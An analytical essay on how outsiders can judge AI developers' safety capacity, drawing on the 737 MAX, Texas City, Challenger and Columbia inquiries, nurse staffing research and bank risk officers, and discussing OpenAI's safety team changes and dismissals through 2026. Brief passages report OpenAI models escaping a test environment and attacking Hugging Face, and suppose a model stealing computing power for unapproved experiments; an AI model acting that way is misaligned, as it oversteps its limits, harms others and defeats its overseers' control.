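Some Boeing employees check the company's aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. When Boeing surveyed them in November 2016, 39 per cent said they had experienced "undue pressure", according to a congressional investigation reported by The New Daily (2020). DeFazio and Larsen, who led the investigation, add that 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. But more than 80 per cent were confident that Boeing had procedures for dealing with it, so a manager could have summarised the same survey as good news.

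The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. In June 2018, a supervisor on its assembly line told senior managers that schedule pressure was creating safety problems. One MAX crashed four months later and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, and regulators grounded the aircraft. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* reported that Congress learned of an internal Boeing survey from an individual, not from the documents Boeing formally handed over. In June 2019 and March 2020, more than two years after the survey, the FAA sent Boeing letters about possible pressure on the surveyed employees, according to Claims Journal (2020).

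Boeing officials had also told the FAA at least twice that the pilots' manual did not need to mention MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down, arguing that it operated only far outside normal flight. On both fatal flights, MCAS activated during normal flight.

The survey results suggested that problems might not reach the regulator, but the survey did not cover MCAS, so it could not have revealed what was wrong with the aircraft. Business Jet Traveler reported that, according to congressional investigators, one of the employees who represented the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not take them to the regulator, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them.

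### Warnings and false reassurance

| Case | Warnings that did not prevent the event | Signs that falsely reassured |
|---|---|---|
| Texas City | Budget cuts, a major fire, the consultants' survey | A low injury rate |
| Davis-Besse | Two similar cases of corrosion in 1987 | The 1993 judgement and the regulator's good opinion |
| Deepwater Horizon | Workers' complaints, overdue inspections | No lost-time injuries, misread tests |
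| 737 MAX | The 2016 survey, employees' objections | Boeing's account of when MCAS operated |

Texas City's managers responded to some of these warnings with meetings, programmes and new goals, but they mostly worked on the wrong problem. After process accidents in 2004, they told workers to follow the rules more strictly. Managers could truthfully have told an outsider that they had responded, so a more useful question would have been whether anyone had repaired the gauge on the tower, which managers knew was faulty before the restart.

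More people also saw the reassuring signs than the worrying ones. BP's injury rate counted towards bonuses, while the year's three major accidents at Texas City were missing from the safety reports to its board. The federal workplace safety regulator concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which kept its attention away from places like Texas City. The consultants' survey and Boeing's survey of its certification staff became public only after people had died.

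Outsiders judging an AI developer seldom see internal objections either, so a lack of visible warnings is weak evidence that nobody inside is worried.

### How often did the same signs appear without an accident?

These four cases are famous because something went badly wrong. As with Snorre A, to judge their warning signs we need to know how often the same signs appeared without an accident, but inquiries don't cover refineries that cut their budgets and had no explosion.

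A failing that most businesses share can contribute to a disaster but help very little in predicting where it will happen. In early 2004, BP's internal auditors reviewed safety audits of 35 BP businesses, including the one that ran the Texas City refinery, and found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 of them. If a forecaster had known only that exactly one of the 35 would have a disaster, each would have had a 1 in 35 chance, or 2.9 per cent. Learning that a business had these problems would have raised its chance to at most 1 in 28, or 3.6 per cent.

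The Baker panel compared BP's five US refineries more closely. It found that all five tolerated serious departures from safe practice and seemed complacent about serious process risks. The panel surveyed their workforces in May 2006, and the table gives the percentage of employees in jobs related to process safety who answered favourably.

| Favourable view | Texas City | Toledo | Whiting | Carson | Cherry Point |
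|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refinery encourages people to raise process safety concerns | 72 | 67 | 87 | 86 | 95 |
| Workers bother to report minor process incidents and near misses | 47 | 56 | 62 | 54 | 77 |
| Short-term financial goals do not compromise process safety | 56 | 54 | 69 | 80 | 83 |

Toledo scored about as badly as Texas City. Toledo was below the five-refinery average on 56 of the 65 survey questions, and Texas City was below it on 62. However, the survey took place 14 months after the explosion, when BP had already promised to spend $1 billion at Texas City and was restarting units there only after inspecting every piece of equipment. Texas City employees may have answered more favourably than they would have in 2004 because of these changes, or less favourably because they had lost colleagues.

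Reports written before the explosion allow a fairer comparison. In June 2004, consultants at Toledo reported that safety did not exist as a value throughout the organisation and that people consistently said cost and production came first. Seven months later, the Telos consultants heard much the same at Texas City. Only Texas City had an explosion on that scale. A fire killed two workers at Toledo in September 2022, but that was 18 years after the warning, too long a delay for it to be of much use to a forecaster.

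Technical faults also went uncorrected at refineries that had no disaster. At Whiting, the panel's consultants found that a fault might have disabled the system protecting a tower from excess pressure. Operators had been recording the abnormal readings for two years. At Texas City, the tower that overflowed in 2005 had filled beyond the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of its start-ups over the previous five years. Flammable material had escaped from its vent stack in eight serious incidents. Each time nothing exploded, people had another reason to think that running the tower this way was safe.

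Boeing's survey has no comparison group. It covered employees working on a range of airliners, so the same 39 per cent applied to programmes that had no such crashes. Nobody can say whether 39 per cent was unusual without similar figures from other years or manufacturers.

Some signs set Texas City apart. It accounted for over 90 per cent of BP's refining losses from process accidents in the first part of 2004, and for 45 per cent over five years. Its leaks and other releases of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. It ranked 79th of 82 American refineries for the share of time its equipment was available to run. This record of fires and leaks pointed to Texas City much more clearly than complaints that management puts production first, which would have pointed to Toledo as well. That fits the evidence from the chemical company in the previous section, where past incidents predicted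 later ones better than the survey did.

### Judging warnings after the event

People who know how something ended tend to think they could have predicted it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), using accounts of little-known historical events. Participants who were told the outcome rated it as more likely, given the earlier facts, than participants who were not. Those who were told were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them.

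Knowing the outcome also affects judgements of fault. Caplan, Posner and Cheney, in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases in which patients were harmed. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

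Kamin and Rachlinski tested a situation closer to an accident inquiry in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent said yes. Another group had the same evidence about the risk but also learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. In this group, 57 per cent judged the city negligent.

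The warnings at Texas City were written before the explosion, but the investigators who went through 30,000 documents afterwards knew which ones had turned out to matter. For example, the safety plan predicted a death eight days before the explosion. But 23 workers had died at the site in the previous 30 years. If those deaths had come singly and at random, the chance of at least one more within 12 to 18 months would have been between 54 and 68 per cent. Anyone who knew the site's history could have made the same prediction in most years. The prediction was also of a death from any cause, such as a fall, rather than of an explosion that killed 15 people.

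The refinery's safety manager gave a more specific warning a month before the explosion, writing in an email that the site was "on the verge of something bigger happening". To judge how much weight that email deserved, an investigator would need to know how many safety managers at other refineries wrote similar ones and were wrong, and inquiries rarely collect those emails. Researchers could avoid this problem with AI developers by recording the warning signs at every company now, before anyone knows which will have a serious failure.

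## Does the size or stability of the safety staff predict anything?

The Texas City refinery cut training before its explosion, but one refinery can't show how often such cuts lead to harm. Hospitals allow a better test because there are many of them, patients die often enough to give reliable rates, and nurses do much of the monitoring that keeps complications from becoming fatal.

### Nurses and patient deaths

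In *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (2002), Aiken, Clarke and colleagues asked 10,184 nurses at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals how many patients each had looked after on their last shift. They compared each hospital's average with deaths within 30 days of admission among 232,342 surgical patients. They adjusted for the patients' age, illnesses and type of operation, and for each hospital's size, teaching role and technology.

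Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7 per cent higher odds of death. About 2 per cent of the patients died, so one more patient per nurse corresponds to roughly 1.3 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Later research suggests effects of similar size. *Registered nurse, healthcare support worker, medical staffing levels and mortality*, a study of English hospitals, gives 6 per cent as the typical figure.

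A hospital with few nurses may also be short of doctors, equipment and money, and any of these could raise its death rate. Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues (2018) reduced this problem in *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* by following 138,133 patients and comparing each ward's staffing with its own average. A patient's risk of death rose by about 3 per cent for each day spent on a ward with fewer nurses than usual.

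Laws that set a minimum number of nurses come closer to an experiment, because they force some hospitals to hire. Queensland introduced such a law in 2016. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 hospitals bound by the law with 28 that were not. Two years later, the odds of death had fallen by 11 per cent in the hospitals bound by the law and risen by 7 per cent in the others, though the rise could be chance. Queensland did not pick the hospitals at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

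California's nurse staffing law had a less encouraging result. Cook's *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* reports that hospitals below the legal minimum reduced the number of patients per nurse, but their patients' outcomes improved no more than those at other hospitals. *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation* compared California with 12 states without such a law and found that staffing rose but the effects on quality were mixed.

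The people a hospital hires to meet a quota may not be as good as its existing staff. *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) found fewer deaths on wards at three English hospitals where there were more registered nurses and where those nurses were more senior, according to the summary in the Massachusetts Nurses Association's *Research Linking Safe Patient Limits to Patient Safety*. Extra agency nurses and healthcare support workers made no detectable difference. Perhaps California's hospitals hired people who added less than the nurses they already had, though the studies of the law don't establish that.

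### When experienced people leave

A team can stay the same size while losing most of the people who know how it works. *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts* (Moscelli, Mello and colleagues, 2024) tested whether staff turnover affects patients. It followed all 148 English organisations that run general hospitals, month by month, from April 2010 to March 2019. It compared each organisation with itself within the same year, so lasting differences in wealth or equipment could not explain the results.

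An average organisation employed 1,685 nurses. When about 20 more of them than usual left in a month, 35 more patients died per 100,000 admissions in the following month. That is an increase of about 1.3 per cent on the baseline 30-day death rate of 2.69 per cent. (The paper's figure of 8.89 per cent mistakenly treats 239 extra deaths a month across England as deaths per 100,000 admissions.) When about seven more senior doctors than usual left, there were 14 more deaths per 100,000 admissions.

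The link appeared only among emergency patients. Deaths did not increase significantly after planned operations, perhaps because staff have more time to prepare for them.

Moscelli and colleagues adjusted for the number of staff, so empty posts alone don't explain the result. They found no significant link between the number of staff and deaths, which seems to contradict the other nursing studies. But a hospital's total staff changes little within a year, so comparing one month with the next can hardly detect its effect.

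Understaffing can also cause turnover. In Pennsylvania, each additional patient per nurse raised the odds of burnout by 23 per cent. Among nurses who were both burned out and dissatisfied, 43 per cent intended to leave within a year, compared with 11 per cent of those who were neither. Each departure adds to the workload of those who stay, unless the hospital quickly hires a replacement.

### NASA's safety staff before Challenger

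The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a booster joint that rubber O-rings were meant to seal. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, titled one chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference where engineers discussed the joint the evening before the launch.

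The commission found that NASA had cut its safety, reliability and quality staff at headquarters and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" after the first few test flights, and managers apparently assumed that routine flights would need less checking. But more flights meant more hardware to prepare and more faults to investigate, so Marshall's safety staff had more work even as it shrank.

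The commission said these people should have analysed the trend in problems with the booster's main joints, but nobody did. Engineers had found a problem on only one of the first nine flights, but they found one on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last. Marshall's head of quality later told the commission that once someone assembled the data, it "just jumps off the page at you".

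Total headcount would have been a poor guide to how much checking went on at NASA. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality and another spent a tenth, which adds up to about a third of one full-time job.

It is less clear that a larger staff would have prevented the accident. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) agreed that NASA's safety programmes were "grossly inadequate" but said only that the cuts "may have" fallen disproportionately on safety staff. It blamed the accident mainly on years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and the booster's manufacturer. Information about the faulty joint had already reached every level of shuttle management. More safety staff might have given managers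 a clearer warning, but those managers had already failed to act on several warnings.

NASA later cut costs again. In 1995 the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the agency appeared to have considered safety adequately so far. It also pointed out that NASA would have difficulty knowing how much further it could cut, because nobody can measure shuttle safety directly. An AI developer's managers face the same difficulty when deciding how many safety staff they need.

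### Counting safety staff at AI developers

By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16 in 2024. The count covers only people who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful systems. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) notes that OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its current models. OpenAI as a whole grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024, so the group's share of staff fell more steeply than its headcount, from roughly 4 per cent to roughly 1 per cent. These figures predate several reorganisations and are weak evidence of OpenAI's staffing at the end of 2026.

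Comparing the size of OpenAI's safety staff with that of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would require the companies to count the same jobs. One company might include the engineers who train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, the security staff who guard the model and the lawyers who write the usage policy. Another might count only researchers who study how to control future systems. The first would look far better staffed, though both counts could be truthful.

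Even when people agree on who counts as safety staff, the number of safety staff and their share of all staff can move in opposite directions. Here is a made-up example of a developer that grows quickly over two years.

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 50 | 100 |
| All staff | 500 | 2,000 |
| Safety share of staff | 10% | 5% |
| Models to test before release | 4 | 12 |
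| Safety staff per model | 12.5 | 8.3 |

The developer can say that it has doubled its safety staff, and a critic can reply that safety's share of the company has halved, but neither figure shows whether the team can do its work. The falling share may not matter if most of the 1,500 new employees sell subscriptions. But the number of models has tripled, so there are a third fewer safety staff for each one. Evidence from outside AI supports measuring staff against workload in this way. The nursing studies counted patients per nurse, and the Rogers Commission objected that Marshall's safety staff had shrunk as flights increased.

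Staff per model is still only a rough measure. A minor update needs less testing than a model with new abilities, and good software can let one person do the work of five. If AI models run many of the tests, headcount will be a weaker indicator of how much testing is done, though someone still has to decide whether the results are good enough.

### The promise of computing power

Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to Superalignment, a new team formed to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Salib (2024) points out in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that this was a large commitment for a company whose main expense is computing.

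The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power, and Fortune later reported that it had never received the promised share.

A safety team's share of computing power is in one respect a more useful figure than its headcount, because large experiments are hard to do without computing power. But a percentage means little until the company says what it is a percentage of. OpenAI's promise referred to the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. If a developer with 100 units of computing power promises 20 of them to its safety team and then grows to 500 units, it can keep its promise while giving the team 4 per cent of its total.

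What the company counts as safety work also matters. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the same training run as safety research or as product development. Annual figures for what the team actually used would be more informative than a promise, provided the company kept its definition of safety work the same.

### Closing a team and spreading its work

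OpenAI closed or reorganised several safety teams between 2024 and 2026, including Superalignment. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) described a merger of safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, as the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. A month later, a dispute arose over the preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

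| Date | Team | What happened | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Dissolved after its leaders resigned | Some remaining staff did similar work in other teams |
| October 2024 | AGI readiness | Disbanded as its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, left | Various teams, with some projects going to a new mission alignment team |
| July 2026 | Safety organisation | Merged with research | A combined group under one vice-president |
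| July 2026 | Preparedness | Disbanded, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | Senior staff responsible for separate subjects |

OpenAI told Constantin that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team". It said the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, on biological and chemical risks, and on AI self-improvement all reported to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The two accounts largely agree that senior people in existing teams took charge of individual risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

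There is a reasonable case for spreading safety work in this way. A biologist who sits with the engineers training a model can notice a problem months before release, while a separate team may see the model only when it is nearly finished. Engineers can also stop worrying about safety if they see it as a separate team's job. Specialists in biology and in hacking need different skills, so they may not be able to check each other's work even if they are on the same team.

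Spreading safety work across teams makes it easier to miss dangers that span more than one specialty. Suppose one specialist finds that a model is fairly good at stealing passwords, and another finds that it can run long research projects without help. Each result may look acceptable alone, but a model with both abilities might steal computing power to run experiments that nobody approved. Someone has to be responsible for considering such combinations. Constantin judged that no single team at OpenAI now had the whole picture. A head of safety could put the results together, but only with enough time and staff.

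After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission concluded that NASA needed both a strong central safety authority and a panel of people involved in day-to-day operations. The Johnson Space Center, which managed the shuttle programme, had many safety engineers, but they lacked expertise in the boosters, which the Marshall Space Flight Center supervised. Marshall's own safety staff worked close to the boosters and still missed the trend in O-ring damage.

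What happens to the team's tasks is therefore stronger evidence than the announcement of a closure. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI's next major model gets the same tests as the last one, and whether there is an overall judgement of its risks with a named person or group responsible for it. If they find both, the reorganisation probably did little immediate harm. Missing tests or separate reports that nobody has combined would justify the critics' concern.

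### What can departures tell an outsider?

Salib argued that the 2024 resignations from OpenAI should cause alarm. He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for a researcher worried about dangerous AI to work, with the strongest models to study and plenty of money. People who gave that up must therefore have concluded that the company no longer supported their work. He also considered whether OpenAI no longer needed them, but thought that researchers as talented as Sutskever and Leike could then have moved to other well-paid jobs inside the company.

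Departures from OpenAI would be stronger evidence of serious dissatisfaction if leaving meant giving up safety work, because it takes less dissatisfaction to make someone leave when they can easily do the work elsewhere. Leike and Sutskever didn't have to give it up. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees, to continue similar research, and Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence. Brundage left for independent policy research.

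Such moves can still harm the company that loses people, even if the field loses nobody. A researcher who goes to a rival takes knowledge of which tests are unreliable and which past problems nearly became serious. Moscelli and colleagues suggest that lost experience and disrupted teamwork may help explain why deaths rise after hospital staff leave. Their turnover figures include nurses who moved to another English hospital.

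Ordinary turnover also produces many departures. English nurses left their hospital organisations at an average rate of 2.35 per cent a month, or about 25 per cent a year. If AI safety researchers left at the same rate, independently of each other, a team of ten would have a 94 per cent chance of losing at least one person in a year, so a single resignation would be almost no evidence of trouble. The team would have only a 2 per cent chance of losing six or more. But among 30 such teams, there would be a 45 per cent chance that at least one lost that many, even if nothing was wrong at any of them.

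At the same rate, a group of 30 would lose about five people in eight months. OpenAI's AGI safety group lost about 14 in roughly that time, according to Kokotajlo, which is hard to explain as ordinary turnover. Nurses are an imperfect comparison, since AI researchers get more outside offers and may leave when a respected leader does. The departure rate in OpenAI's other research teams over the same months would be a better comparison. If those teams had also lost nearly half their people, the cause would more likely be the job market or the company as a whole than its treatment of safety.

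Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, though he couldn't speak for all of them. His account makes management's priorities a plausible common cause. But he had himself resigned in protest, and OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record.

The months after a wave of departures can help show how much it matters. A company that quickly hires people of similar experience and gives them the same computing power has probably limited the damage. One that leaves the posts empty, or fills them with junior staff while releasing models faster, has less capacity for safety work, whatever its reasons. Zaranko and colleagues' results suggest counting senior staff separately, because ten new graduates may not replace five researchers who knew where the last model's tests had failed.

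## Does it matter how safety leaders are treated?

A company can hire a large safety team and still ignore the person who leads it. Some of the best data on whether that person's standing matters comes from banking. Large banks appoint a chief risk officer to watch for losses across the whole business and describe the job in their filings, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested all of these banks at once.

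### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, used company filings from 1994 to 2009 to score 72 banking groups that together held 78 per cent of American banking assets. The score drew on six facts. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer held executive rank, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience, and whether it met more often than average. Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six into one index, using a statistical method that gave most weight to facts that tended to go together.

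The index leaves out the reporting line, meaning who receives the risk managers' reports. Ellul and Yerramilli explained in their 2010 version that about a quarter of the yearly records did not disclose whether the managers' risk committee answered to the board or to the chief executive. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) added the reporting line to an alternative index and got similar results.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger by "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days, or about 13 days a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis (roughly the step from an average bank to one ahead of five-sixths of the others) had about 11 per cent lower tail risk during it. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. When the researchers compared each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010, the same improvement in score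 was associated with 13 per cent lower tail risk the following year. For an average bank, that would mean an average fall of about 4.1 per cent on its worst days instead of 4.7 per cent.

The officer's own standing may explain only part of this. When Ellul and Yerramilli tested relative pay and board oversight separately, higher profits in the crisis were associated mainly with a better-paid risk officer, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with an experienced, active board committee. It is also unclear by what means strong risk managers protected their banks. Higher-scoring banks appeared to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was no longer significant after a fuller adjustment for bank size.

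Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested whether banks' share performance was related to whom the chief risk officer reported to. From July 2007 to December 2008, shares in the 85 banks with detailed records lost 26 per cent on average. After adjustment for 14 other factors, shares in banks where the officer reported to the board of directors did about 24 percentage points better than those of the other banks. Where the officer reported to the chief executive, shares did about 28 points worse. Giving the officer a seat among the top executives made no detectable difference.

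A gap of 52 points is a lot to attribute to who the risk officer reports to, and it comes from only 13 banks. The risk officer reported to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. A single bank whose shares did 50 points better than expected would raise the average of the seven by about seven points. The idea behind the result is still sensible, since a chief executive who wants growth has a reason to soften bad news before it reaches the directors.

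Aebi and colleagues' results suggest that a board risk committee can exist mostly for show. Banks with such a committee did worse than banks without one unless it met often. In their main estimate, the two groups did equally well when the committee met between six and seven times a year, but the average committee met about four times.

### Did the risk officers make the banks safer?

Cautious bankers may both avoid dangerous loans and promote their risk officer, so the promotion could be a sign of caution and not its cause. Losing money could also lead banks to strengthen risk management, which would reverse cause and effect.

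Ellul and Yerramilli examined the second possibility using the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks whose shares fell most that year did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards, and their scores stayed lower. That looks more like a lasting difference in culture than a reaction to losses. Higher scores were still linked to lower tail risk when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any unchanging culture, and when they adjusted for each bank's earlier tail risk. They also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had improved theirs after 1998, and banks with higher predicted scores again had lower tail risk. They still thought it very difficult to tell whether risk managers restrain a bank or a change in its appetite for risk alters both its score and its tail risk.

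The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a cleaner test. It required publicly traded American banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer, and those with at least $10 billion to have a board risk committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them, and with banks just too small for the law to cover. Neither requirement reduced risk, and one comparison gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it. Risk fell after the law passed, but apparently not because of the new officers and committees.

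Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have treated the requirements as a nuisance, or that the people they appointed could not spot serious problems. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) reports that banks' holdings of new and complex financial derivatives soared after they appointed chief risk officers in the early 2000s. The officers may have favoured derivatives because they wanted the highest return for a given level of risk, and other managers may have felt freer to take risks once someone else was responsible for managing them. Kim Pernell, who led the research, told the University of Toronto that the appointments had increased the risky behaviour they were supposed to reduce.

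The Dodd-Frank study tested the effect of having a risk officer, not of having a powerful one. It could not determine from company filings whether the officers reported to the board's risk committee, as the law required. Both sets of results can therefore be right. Filling the post because the law requires it reveals very little about a bank's priorities, unlike choosing to give the officer high rank. By the same reasoning, a safety post that an AI developer creates under legal pressure, or in the week after a scandal, is weak evidence of readiness.

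### Safety staff who depend on the people they check

NASA's safety staff were missing from the decisive discussion before the Challenger accident in 1986. In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return, killing seven astronauts. Safety representatives had attended the meetings about the foam, but their presence made little difference. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they had not raised questions independently.

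The board attributed this partly to funding and authority. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for resources even though they were supposed to check its decisions, and they could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. The board recommended that NASA's headquarters safety office have direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff and its own funding. Who sets the safety budget, and whether that person also answers for the schedule, is therefore more informative than a safety leader's title or attendance at meetings.

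### Why silence can be the worse sign

Most warnings inside a company come from ordinary employees. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports that employees at more than 1,000 American companies made through hotlines and similar channels. Companies with more reports later faced fewer government fines and lawsuits, and paid less when they did face them. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with about 7 per cent fewer lawsuits and 20 per cent lower settlements over three years.

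Stubben and Welch argue in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a summary of the research, that many internal reports can mean managers are trying to find problems before a court or regulator does, and not necessarily that there are many problems. According to a NAVEX Global (2018) article about the findings, many executives told the researchers their goal was to have no reports at all. A company can easily achieve that by not telling employees about the hotline or by making them afraid to use it.

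NAVEX sells whistleblowing systems and supplied the data, so it has an interest in the result. The companies that used their systems most were also older and more profitable, and good management could explain both why they had more reports and why they had fewer lawsuits. Many of the reports were about theft, harassment or accounting, which have little to do with explosions or dangerous AI.

Employees tend to take complaints outside a company when they don't trust its internal channels, as at the nuclear plants that Morrow and colleagues surveyed. Suppose one AI developer receives 40 internal safety reports in a year and another receives five, and two employees at each go to the press. The first company probably has the healthier system, but outsiders see only two public complaints at each and can't tell the companies apart.

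### How AI developers have treated their safety leaders

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that the company should devote much more effort to "getting ready for the next generations of models", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do", in a response reposted in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added that it would be acceptable for safety work to delay releases. OpenAI largely conceded Leike's criticism, which makes it much stronger evidence than if the company had denied it.

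The same month, news broke that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that the clause allowing it to do so should never have existed, and that he was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. Until then, an employee's quiet departure from OpenAI was not a reliable sign that they were content.

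In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). They asked AI companies to stop using agreements to silence criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It has not published how many people use the hotline or what happens to their reports, though Stubben and Welch's research suggests this information would be useful.

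OpenAI has also changed its head of preparedness several times. Aleksander Mądry held the post for about nine months before OpenAI moved him to other research in July 2024. Altman described the new work as very important. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes a former senior employee who was more alarmed, and who recalled a time when Mądry was the only safety-focused person "who was empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the official in that headline, had left the role by April 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised the job at $555,000 a year plus shares. That pay would count in the job's favour on Ellul and Yerramilli's index, which doesn't measure how long anyone stays.

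Johannes Heidecke lasted longer, spending two years as head of safety systems. The merger that accompanied his departure in July 2026 put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Stan noted that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Glaese may well give safety researchers better access to new models. But she is also responsible for research that makes those models more capable, so when safety conflicts with that research, she has to resolve the conflict herself before it reaches anyone higher up. Neither the banks nor NASA is a close test of this arrangement, but the Columbia board's concern about safety staff who depend on the programme they check applies to it.

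Anthropic's staff have also criticized the company publicly. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards there, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not identify a decision that Anthropic had got wrong. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. Because the letter contains no specific claim to check, it is better evidence of Sharma's state of mind than of Anthropic's preparations.

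### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

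OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave its position both publicly and in an internal memo. The company did not say publicly what information the three had mishandled.

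The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of a leak to the news site The Information and said they had followed the working norms of the time. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with people at other companies.

Both accounts could be true. Employees often work around a written rule that nobody enforces, so OpenAI could be right that the researchers broke a rule, and the researchers could be right that everyone worked that way. The timing also fits both accounts. A company that resented an embarrassing investigation might dismiss the people who helped with it, but employees are also most likely to share something confidential when they work with outsiders on an investigation.

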